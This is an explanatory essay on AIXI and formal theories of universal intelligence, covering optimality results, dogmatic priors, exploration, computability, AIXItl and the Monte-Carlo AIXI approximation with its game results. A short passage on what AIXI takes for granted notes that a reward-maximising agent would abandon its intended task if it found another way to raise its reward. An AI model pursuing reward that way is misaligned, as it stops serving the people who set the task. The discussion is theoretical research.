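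Chollet objects to the single absolute scale of Legg and Hutter's measure. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but would not survive long on Venus. He thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited sense, and that any measure has to start from a chosen range of tasks. For now, he would choose tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this dependence on human interests. Their scale still depends on a choice of reference machine, but Chollet's measure requires someone to choose the tasks, their values and the level of skill that counts as adequate.

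Chollet's definition has also drawn objections. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that it assumes a constant rate of learning, and that most learning has no definite endpoint at which to compare two learners. Chollet's threshold of adequate skill provides an endpoint, but an arbitrary one. He also created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of grid puzzles based on his definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

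### What AIXI takes for granted

Something outside AIXI must produce the reward in each of its percepts. A chess-playing AIXI might receive a reward of 1 for each game it wins, but nothing in its equation refers to chess. If it found another way to increase its reward, the equation would give it no reason to prefer winning games.

The environment must be computable, but it does not have to be simple, stay the same, or ever repeat itself. Hutter had in mind an agent with a video camera that might live for four billion cycles and almost never see the same image twice. Such an agent could not benefit from a record of what worked in each exact situation. AIXI instead treats its entire history as the current situation and relies on short programs to predict the future from the past.

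AIXI also needs unlimited computation, for two reasons. First, looking ahead takes an enormous amount of computation even when the agent knows the environment. With only two possible actions and two possible percepts in each cycle, there are about a trillion different futures over 20 cycles. A large enough computer could still evaluate them all. Second, AIXI must find all the programs that fit the history, which no computer can do, just as none can compute K.

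Finally, the agent is separate from its environment, because neither of Hutter's two machines can read or alter the other's private work tape. AIXI can therefore consider how an action will affect its future percepts, but not how the action might affect the machine running AIXI. The equation assumes that the agent will still exist to choose aₘ, whatever it does before then.

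## In what sense is AIXI optimal?

AIXI gets the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure because the measure and the agent use the same weights, so anyone who doubts the weights will want another reason to think that AIXI acts well. Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proved two properties of Bayesian agents that seemed to provide such a reason. However, one turned out to belong to every policy, and the other does not apply to AIXI's own class of environments. Hutter later conjectured that AIXI eventually acts as well as possible, on average over time, in every computable environment, but this turned out to be false.

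### Unbeaten, like everyone else

Another agent can do better than AIXI in some environments only by doing worse in others, and Hutter's theorem limits how much it can gain for a given loss. If the agent loses 0.1 of value in just one environment, which has a 10-bit program, it can gain at most 0.4 in an environment with a 12-bit program, or at most 0.025 in one with an 8-bit program. The same gain over AIXI therefore requires a larger loss elsewhere when the environment is simpler. But the theorem only restates that AIXI maximises a weighted average, and different weights would give different limits.

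Pareto optimality looks more objective because its definition does not use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal because a policy that beat it in this way would have a higher weighted average, and AIXI's is already the highest.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. If a rival seems to improve on an agent that never does anything, the two must act differently at some point in some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 in every cycle if the agent does nothing at that point, and 0 in every cycle if it does anything else. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well as the idle agent in every environment. The same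 construction works for any policy, even an uncomputable one, because the environment needs to contain only one of the policy's actions. Hutter had correctly described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but every agent meets it.

### Learning to act well where some policy can

Hutter's other theorem has more content. He calls a policy self-optimising in a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best achievable in every environment in the class. He proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a given class, the Bayesian agent for that class is too.

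Call the gap between an agent's value and the best achievable value its shortfall. The Bayesian agent has the highest weighted value, so the weighted sum of its shortfalls cannot exceed a rival's. If the rival's shortfall is at most Δ in every environment, that sum is at most Δ. Shortfalls are never negative, so the true environment μ contributes no more than the whole sum, and

shortfall of the Bayesian agent in μ ≤ Δ / w(μ)

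If μ has a weight of 1/1024 and the rival comes within 0.00001 of the best value everywhere, the Bayesian agent comes within about 0.01. As the rival's shortfall shrinks to zero, so does the agent's. A poor prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, as in Solomonoff's theorem.

The theorem applies only to classes of environments in which some policy succeeds. Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. Each has a fixed set of states, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and some policy can keep returning to every state. One successful policy acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best plan for those estimates. In a lifetime of a million cycles, it might act at random for about 10,000.

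With discounting, Hutter's result requires the agent's horizon to grow without limit, as it does if cycle k has weight 1/k². The result doesn't cover an agent that discounts by a constant factor α, because any long enough period of exploration takes up a substantial share of the total weight on its future rewards.

The class of all computable environments is not one of these classes, because it contains both versions of the two unmarked doors, and no policy can come close to the best average in both. The theorem therefore applies to Bayesian agents built for classes where mistakes are easier to recover from, but not to AIXI. This is true even if AIXI's real environment allows recovery, because its prior still includes environments that don't, and the possibility of being in one of them can determine what it does.

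### A prior that forbids experiments

Suppose an agent has two buttons. If it presses only the left one, it receives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. The agent's prior assigns probability 0.99 to an environment in which pressing the right button even once ends all future reward, and 0.01 to the true environment, in which the right button gives a reward of 1 every time.

Measured as average reward per cycle, pressing left is worth 0.5. Pressing right is worth

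0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

so the agent presses left. It receives 0.5, just as both hypotheses predicted, and their probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01. In the next cycle the calculation is the same. The agent presses left forever and loses half the available reward.

If the experiment fails here, the agent loses all later reward, so it needs a probability of success above one half however long it expects to live. A longer life would help if the agent lost only one cycle's reward when an experiment failed.

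Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable prior does this to AIXI, with any computable policy in place of "always press left". They start from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν. While the agent follows the chosen policy, ν behaves exactly as ξ predicts. After the first deviation it pays nothing, forever. The new prior is the mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. As long as the agent obeys the policy, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their shares, which are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01 the shares are about 0.99 and 0.01, as in the button example. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the threat of hell keeps AIXI following an arbitrary policy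 until it expects almost no further reward.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a very bad policy. In one example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that policy does worse than someone guessing by coin toss. An AIXI that counted only the next reward would succeed at this task, because it would ignore the threat of later ruin.

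Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent that lives for m cycles. Every program on their reference machine starts with m arbitrary bits, and each bit determines whether the machine flips the corresponding action before passing it to the environment. All patterns of flips are equally likely, so the environment receives every possible series of actions with the same probability, whatever the agent does. No action is better than another, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. The machine is contrived, since it has no program of m bits or fewer and an agent with a longer life would need a different machine.

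### Why the prior wears off in prediction but not in action

Changing the reference machine does little lasting harm to a predictor. Leike and Hutter estimate that the machine behind the dogmatic prior can imitate the ordinary one with an interpreter of about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits when ε is 0.01. For Solomonoff's predictor, 7 extra bits raise the limit on total expected error over an infinite sequence by about 5, but the agent with the buttons loses half the available reward in every cycle under the same change.

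The difference comes from what the predictor and the agent observe. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so every hypothesis is tested on every bit, and a hypothesis that gave the bit a low probability loses weight. The two hypotheses about the buttons disagree only about what happens after the agent presses the right button. The agent never presses it, so neither hypothesis ever makes a mistake, and the agent perfectly predicts everything it sees.

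Hutter proved in his 2005 book that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy. But its beliefs about actions it does not take can stay wrong forever without causing bad predictions about the actions it does take. Limiting its prediction error therefore does not limit the reward it loses, and Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

Legg and Hutter's intelligence scores depend on the reference machine in the same way. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which one first action gives a reward of 1 forever and the other gives 0 forever. Some universal prior gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Under that prior, policies that start with the right action score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001. An AIXI built for another reference machine may well start with the wrong action. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that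 does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

### Optimal in the long run

A prior can mislead an agent for a while, but one might hope that enough experience would correct it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, formalize this hope in two ways. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its value approaches the best value achievable from the position it has reached. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between these two values, averaged over time, approaches zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided the fraction of time they take up approaches zero.

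Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter report his result as showing that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets this standard, because every such agent eventually stops exploring in some environments.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work through a small case in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. A safe action always yields a reward of 0.5. A risky action yields nothing before some unknown cycle and a reward of 1 from that cycle onwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never yielding a reward and spreads the rest over the possible starting cycles, with early ones more likely. Each cycle counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Initially, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875 and always playing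 safe is worth 0.5, so the agent should experiment.

Now suppose it tries the risky action in cycle 100 and receives nothing. The probability that the action will never pay is now 102/103. A further try is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts to pay in cycle 150, the agent won't find out.

This prior is not dogmatic and involves no threat of ruin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on agents that learn alongside one another, attributes AIXI's failure to badly chosen priors. Orseau's result is more serious because it covers every fixed prior.

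Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better, and found that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and the right button gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of right presses, because they lose too much reward. But in another environment, identical up to that time, a long enough run of right presses leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent can't distinguish the two environments, so it never makes that run and gets a value of at most 0.5 when at least 0.75 is available.

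No computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal either. As with Putnam's sequence, one can write an environment that calculates which action the policy will take and rewards any action except that one.

Whether an uncomputable policy can be weakly optimal depends on the discount. Weakly optimal policies exist if α is constant. Lattimore and Hutter's example usually acts as if the true environment were the first one in a fixed list that fits the history, but in cycle k it has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k cycles. If cycle k instead has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, which Hutter finds appealing. No deterministic policy is then weakly optimal, because the agent might have to experiment for as long as it has already lived to unlock a hidden reward, and repeating experiments of that length would take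 up a fixed share of its life.

### Adding exploration

These results suggest that AIXI needs a separate reason to explore. The simplest fix is Thompson sampling, a method introduced in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for about as long as its planning horizon, and then draws again.

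In the button example, the agent draws the environment in which the right button gives 1 about once in every hundred draws. It then presses right and receives 1, which permanently rules out the threat of ruin. A dogmatic prior can delay this discovery but not prevent it, because the probability of the true environment never falls to zero.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best achievable value approaches zero. The theorem holds for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, including the class of all computable environments. It gives no rate of convergence, so the improvement may take arbitrarily long. Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it keeps making occasional tests that lose reward. Later papers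 describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 paper left that question open.

Other repairs make the agent seek information directly. Lattimore's BayesExp explores whenever it expects to gain more information than a slowly falling threshold, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal as long as its horizon grows more slowly than its age. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal provided its horizon does not keep growing. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not cover Inq, because Inq chooses some of its actions at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in cycle t will explore infinitely often, even though that probability shrinks to zero. Inq considers experiments of every length, and its probability of pursuing one depends on how much it expects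 the results to change its beliefs, measured by KL divergence.

Another possibility is to make the agent optimistic. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, proved that an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally in any finite class of deterministic environments, and that the number of errors it makes is bounded. Given the two buttons, such an agent would press the right-hand one immediately.

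This exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, an agent faces 1,001 slot machines. One is known to pay 0.999 every time. Of the other thousand, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. A Bayesian agent plays the known machine and, over 1,000 cycles, earns 1 less in total than it would have by always playing the best machine. Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and loses about 500 by the same measure. It then earns an extra 0.001 per cycle, so it needs half a million cycles to recover the loss. Asymptotic optimality favours the agent that searches, but most people, having limited lives, would prefer the Bayesian agent's choice.

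### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

Now suppose that the right button really leads to ruin. AIXI with the dogmatic prior presses left forever and earns 0.5 per cycle, which is the best possible result. Thompson sampling still has a 1 per cent chance of pressing right at each draw, so the chance of ruin within a hundred draws is 63 per cent, and ruin is certain in the long run.

An agent can still count as asymptotically optimal after falling into an inescapable trap where every policy earns nothing, because the definitions compare it with the best policy from its present position. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this problem and thought it unavoidable for learning in such general environments. Regret is a stricter standard: the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy from the beginning. Leike and colleagues proved that the regret of Thompson sampling per cycle shrinks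 to zero if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and its horizon does not grow too fast. If the agent cannot recover, one early mistake can reduce its reward in every later cycle.

Cohen and colleagues showed in 2020 that the danger extends beyond Thompson sampling. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, for any event, such as the agent's own destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose any recurring opportunity to cause it. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

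The proof shows that the agent must keep retrying actions that have failed. Suppose it has tried some series of actions a hundred times in a situation that keeps recurring, and then gives up. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen and gives maximum reward forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. To be optimal in every computable environment, the agent has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every later failure, and to every other computable course of action. If one of them has at least a fixed positive chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent will eventually be destroyed.

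The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by lacking that ability. But preventing every fatal action by an agent in the real world would require taking away much of what it can do, just as psychiatric hospitals take away pens. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something.

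Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when its prior and experience make further tests look too risky. An agent that never relied on its prior this way would have to test everything, including actions that kill it. But relying on the prior may mean that the agent never presses a harmless button, because it cannot distinguish that button from a lethal one without pressing it. Leaving exploration to a trusted mentor avoids this dilemma only by relying on the mentor's knowledge of what is safe.

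### Is there a reasonable prior?

Defenders of AIXI can accept all this and still call it a standard, as long as they say what it is relative to. Genewein and colleagues, for example, call it optimal relative to the universal prior. On this reading, the agent with the buttons reasoned correctly, since anyone with good evidence of a 99 per cent risk of permanent ruin should also leave the right button alone. The fault is in the agent's prior, which was not based on evidence.

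This defence is sound, but it makes AIXI's authority depend on the choice of a reasonable prior. Genewein and colleagues say that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. But those principles do not determine which machine is used to measure program length, and the dogmatic prior also favours programs that are short on its own machine. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but conclude that it is a theory relative to the choice of machine.

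Several people have tried to pick out the reasonable machines. In 2010 Markus Müller proposed weighting each machine by how easily other machines can imitate it, and looked for weights that this rule would leave unchanged, but none exist. Rathmanner and Hutter's test for natural machines could be extended to require short interpreters in both directions. This would exclude the most contrived machines but might still allow dogmatic ones. Simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about 7 bits. In the other direction, the dogma adds little more than the length of the program for the policy it prescribes, which is very short for "always press left".

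Another condition, which Leike and Hutter credit to Legg and Veness, is that a policy that acts at random should score exactly 1/2. This would rule out the prior in the button example, under which a random policy soon presses right and scores far less. But it would allow a prior that gave a weight of 0.999 to an environment where one first action leads to heaven and the other to hell. A random policy scores about 1/2 there, but the prior still determines AIXI's first move.

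*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone settle on one minimal machine as a Schelling point, a choice people converge on because they expect others to. If the machine also has short interpreters for the constructions used in the paper's proofs, the exact choice of machine has little effect on the paper's bounds. This convention is sensible for prediction, where a few bits make little difference, but for an agent, a good machine may differ from a dogmatic one by just as few bits.

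*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead derives the condition that a class of machines meant to be good for induction must not allow arbitrary weights. This matters for action because Leike and Hutter made the dogmatic prior by giving a huge weight to one hand-picked environment. The condition narrows the search for natural machines but leaves open how much weight a reasonable prior may give to the possibility that an untried action is fatal.

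## How close can a computable program come to AIXI?

No computer could carry out AIXI's calculation, even if everyone agreed on a reasonable prior. A program can approximate it either by considering all computable environments and improving its guesses forever, or by excluding most of those environments and choosing an action within seconds. All the approximations that have learned to play games use the second approach.

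### Degrees of uncomputability

Some quantities are more uncomputable than others, and logicians rank them on a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy. Computable functions are at the bottom, because a program can print the answer and stop. Limit-computable functions, which include Solomonoff's predictions, are one level up. A program can only produce guesses that converge to the right answer. Anything higher requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever halt.

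In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. They then prove that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite lifetime with discounting, is not limit computable on at least one reference machine.

Ties between actions cause part of the trouble. Suppose that pressing the left or right button has a value of exactly 0.5 in either case, but a program has only estimates of these values. The estimates might be 0.49 for left and 0.48 for right at first, then 0.496 and 0.498 after more computation. The lead can keep changing forever, so a program that always reports the current leader may never settle on an action. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The program can then stay with the left button until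 the estimate for the right one is more than ε higher. Because the estimates converge, it will change its answer only a finite number of times.

The rest of the difficulty comes from the agent's endless life. Levin's version of the mixture includes programs that stop printing partway through, but Hutter's formula for an endless life counts only futures in which percepts never stop. An environment that gives a reward of 1 in each of ten cycles and then prints nothing more therefore contributes no value. Applying the formula requires knowing which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter replace this formula with one that adds up rewards as they arrive, so the ten rewards count. With both changes, they obtain a limit-computable version of AIXI whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum.

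Hutter wrote in 2003 that a program could produce actions that eventually converge to AIXI's, although much too slowly to be of direct use. The later results support this claim for actions within ε of the best. They also confirm that if an agent already knows its computable environment, an ordinary program can find a policy within ε of the best, though slowly, even over an infinite lifetime with discounted rewards.

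Agents that explore more than AIXI can also be limit computable. The original BayesExp depends on optimal policies that are generally not limit computable, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) constructs a limit-computable version that is still weakly asymptotically optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that agents seeking information instead of reward have limit-computable versions within ε of the best if their horizon is finite.

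### AIXItl

Someone who needs an action by a deadline cannot wait for guesses to converge. Hutter addressed this with AIXItl, in which t limits the computing steps per cycle and l limits the length of the programs considered.

AIXItl searches through policies. In every cycle it runs all eligible programs of up to l bits for up to t steps each. Each program prints an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow, and AIXItl performs the action with the highest estimate. A more obvious way to limit program length and running time is to average over short, fast environment programs and then plan by brute force. Hutter rejects this because the resulting agent would be guaranteed to match only other brute-force planners, and brute-force chess programs play very poorly under a reasonable time limit.

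AIXItl accepts only programs for which there is a proof that the estimate never exceeds the expected reward under AIXI's mixture. Otherwise, a program that always printed an enormous estimate would always be chosen. Before the first cycle, AIXItl checks whether each string of a chosen length is a valid proof in a fixed system of logic, and keeps the programs that the valid proofs cover. It then discards any program longer than l bits. If a program takes more than t steps in a cycle, AIXItl sets its estimate for that cycle to zero.

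Suppose one program proposes the left button with an estimate of 0.3, another proposes the right button with 0.6, and a third proposes waiting with 0.9. If only the third lacks a proof, AIXItl presses the right button.

No program can compute this expected reward exactly, but a program can approximate it from below. For example, it can add up the rewards it finds in a million steps and print the total. That estimate may be much too low, but it is provably not too high. With larger limits on time, length and proofs, such estimates can come as close as one likes to the best possible value.

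Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof, meaning that AIXItl's estimate is never lower than the other program's. This follows almost directly from its design, because AIXItl always takes the highest estimate available. The theorem doesn't compare the rewards the two would collect. Hutter concedes that a program might act well but be unable to justify a high estimate in time, or that its proof might be too long or not exist. AIXItl may also switch programs at a bad moment and do worse, as a chess player may when taking over someone else's half-finished game.

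The calculation takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle. A 100-bit program is only as long as about a dozen characters of text, but there are about 10³⁰ such programs. A computer that could run a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years to choose one action. The search for proofs takes twice as long with each extra bit of proof length, and Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs.

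Code-breaking shows what an agent loses when its computation is limited. The RSA cipher uses a large public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. A short program can find them by trial and error, but this may take longer than the age of the universe. AIXI ignores running time, so the encryption would hardly hinder it. AIXItl could also break the cipher if its initial search were long enough, but Hutter accepts that no practical search would be.

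Hutter considered it a real achievement to have reduced artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions". If some short, fast program can do a job and justify its estimates, AIXItl can match those estimates using a known amount of computation. But that amount is too large for anyone to carry out, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the program with less.

### Charging for computation time

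AIXItl gives every program the same time limit, whereas Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, gives shorter programs more time. Levin search is meant for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of the computing time for every extra bit of length, so an extra bit lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time would. If a 10-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, the search succeeds after about a million steps in total. With a 20-bit program that needs only 10 steps, the search takes about ten million.

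The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, applies the same trade-off to prediction by roughly halving a hypothesis's weight each time its running time doubles. Under Solomonoff's prior, the extra log loss stays below a fixed limit, but under the speed prior the limit rises with the logarithm of the true program's running time. If that program takes one step per symbol, the limit is about 20 bits higher after a million symbols. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, this one is computable, so Putnam's construction gives a sequence it fails to predict.

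In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues considered methods like Levin search impractical in general, though sometimes successful. They replaced the class of all programs with a much smaller class, chosen so that a computer can average over it exactly and quickly, and replaced AIXI's exhaustive planning with random sampling.

### Predicting with context trees

The smallest part of their predictor estimates the probability of the next bit from counts. After a zeros and b ones, it gives a one the probability

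(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

After three ones and a zero, the estimated probability of a one is 3.5/5, or 0.7. This is slightly closer to one half, the estimate before any data arrive, than the observed frequency of 0.75. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1, so no bit can produce an infinite log loss.

Counting alone still fails on a device that alternates zeros and ones. Keeping separate counts for each context, meaning the bits that came just before, fixes this. Suppose the device has printed 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A zero has been followed by a one four times and never by another zero. The last bit was a zero, so the estimated probability that the next bit is a one is 4.5/5, or 0.9.

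A context tree organises these counts. Its first branch depends on the last bit, its next on the bit before that, and so on, and each endpoint has its own counts. A tree can use more past bits in some contexts than in others, which matters because nobody knows in advance how many are needed. Using too many divides the data among too many contexts, while using too few misses the pattern.

Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, avoids the choice by averaging over all trees up to a maximum depth. A tree starts with a weight of 2^(−c), where c is the length of a simple code for its shape, so large trees start with little. If the maximum depth is one, there are only two trees: one ignores the past and the other looks at the last bit. Each has a weight of one half. The tree that looks at the last bit gives the eight alternating bits 70 times the probability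 that the other tree gives them, so its weight becomes 70/71. The combined probability that the next bit is a one is

70/71 × 0.9 + 1/71 × 0.5 = 0.89

This is the same procedure as Solomonoff's, with two trees in place of all programs.

The number of trees grows extremely fast with depth. There are 677 trees of depth four or less, and at depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several tasks, the number has more than 10²⁸ digits. But the algorithm doesn't have to list them, because at each branching point it can average the probability that the data would have if the tree ended there with the product of the probabilities from the two branches below. Doing this from the bottom of the current path to the top gives the exact average over all the trees, and at depth 96 it takes only about 96 steps per bit.

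To use this in an agent, Veness and colleagues encode actions, observations and rewards as bits. The program uses the actions as context but doesn't predict them. It has a separate set of trees for each bit of the percept, so the 21-bit percepts in tic-tac-toe require 21 sets.

The predictor provably learns the pattern if each percept depends only on the last few cycles, and always in the same way, and if its trees are deep enough. Its total expected squared error grows with the logarithm of the number of cycles. Solomonoff's predictor does better because its total error stays finite. For both, the average error per cycle shrinks to zero. Veness and colleagues also argue that the complete agent approaches the best average reward if it can recover from every mistake, though they say this argument isn't completely rigorous.

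### Planning by sampling

In tic-tac-toe, the agent has nine possible actions, and its observations can take 19,683 values. A naive list of every possible sequence of actions and observations over the next nine cycles would have more than 10⁴⁷ entries. The agent instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures and averages the results.

Each simulation starts from the present history. The agent alternates between picking an action and drawing a percept at random from the context trees' predictions. When it reaches a history not yet in its search tree, it adds that history and chooses random actions up to the planning horizon. It then includes the total reward in the average for every point along the path. After the last simulation, it performs the action with the highest average.

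During the simulations, the agent has to divide its effort between actions that look good and actions it has hardly tried. It picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C √(ln T / Tₐ)

where the average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, Tₐ is the number that chose this action there, and C sets the amount of exploration. Suppose C is 1 and there have been 100 simulations. One action has an average of 0.6 over 90 trials, and another has an average of 0.4 over 10. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.08, so the next simulation tries the action with the lower average. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values that a full search up to the horizon would give.

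During each simulation, the context trees learn from the simulated percepts, and the agent undoes these changes afterwards. The agent can therefore value an experiment for the better choices it would allow later, as in AIXI's equation. But the horizon was only 2 to 12 cycles, too short for many experiments to raise the agent's reward. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions as well, with a probability that slowly declined. In tic-tac-toe, it still chose at random nine times out of ten after 100,000 cycles. AIXI doesn't need these random actions, because it can plan for its whole life.

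### What the program learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without giving it the rules. For eight of the tasks, they list the resources it needed to play optimally or nearly optimally on a workstation of the time. They measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles with random actions turned off.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward |
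|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four identical cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

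In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. An agent can exploit this by playing scissors until it loses to rock, then playing paper. A third of the random rounds end in that loss, so one round in four is a certain win. Wins and losses in the other rounds cancel out on average, so the best possible average reward is 0.25 per round, and the agent achieved it.

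In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, the agent can win at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per round against an opponent that plays a perfect strategy. Its rounded score of 0.06 is consistent with that limit. In tic-tac-toe, a win earns 2 points and takes at least three moves, so the highest possible average is 0.67 points per move. The agent averaged 0.60 against an opponent that moved at random.

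The tiger tasks depend most on planning. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door. It loses one point each time it listens for the tiger, and what it hears is correct 85 per cent of the time. In the extended version, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting but must stand up before it can open a door. Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that tried each first action many times and followed it with random ones. The average reward in the extended task fell from 3.97 to −0.97. The simpler planner did about as well as the tree search on most of the other tasks, so those scores mainly reflect good prediction.

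Veness and colleagues also compared their agent with two earlier learning programs. U-Tree uses statistical tests to divide its history into a small number of states, and Active-LZ predicts using a method from data compression. The new agent matched or beat both on every task where they could be run. Active-LZ improved steadily but much more slowly, and it could not handle tic-tac-toe because it had to go through every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its tests were too slow for long runs. This comparison is somewhat less reliable than the scores against known optima because Veness and colleagues had to write their own version of U-Tree and settle many of its details themselves, though they did tune it separately for each task.

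The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could detect only nearby walls, food it could see or smell, and ghosts in a direct line. Nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more simulations. It sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. It also didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, although the task may be at fault, since the listed rewards include nothing for catching a ghost.

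### The price of a small class

The agent was fast because its hypotheses were simple. Each was a tree that used only a fixed number of recent bits, and splitting the data at one branch didn't affect the calculation in another, so the algorithm could average over many trees in few steps. The work per cycle also stayed the same however long the agent had been running.

In Pac-Man, one cycle takes 26 bits and the trees use about the last 96 bits as context, so the agent's predictions depend on fewer than four cycles. If the agent passes a corner with food and comes back ten cycles later, nothing in its context records the food. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. A 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image has 10,000 bits, about a hundred times the length of the context.

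Some patterns are simple for Solomonoff's predictor but impossible for these trees to learn. A short program can print the sequence 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. But once a run passes 96 zeros, a depth-96 tree's context is all zeros at every step, so the tree cannot predict when the next 1 will come. More data doesn't help, because no tree in the class can count that far.

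The results are good evidence that Bayesian averaging over context trees, combined with tree search, can learn small games from scratch, but much weaker evidence about AIXI. The agent has AIXI's general structure and a similar preference for simple hypotheses, but AIXI is considered universal because it uses the class of all programs, which the agent doesn't. The designers also chose the memory length, horizon and exploration rate separately for each task.

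Veness and colleagues hoped to extend the method by letting branches depend on any yes-or-no question about the history, not just a recent bit. For example, a branch could depend on whether there has been food nearby. But someone would have to choose the questions, and choosing well requires already knowing what matters in the environment.

### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own behaviour

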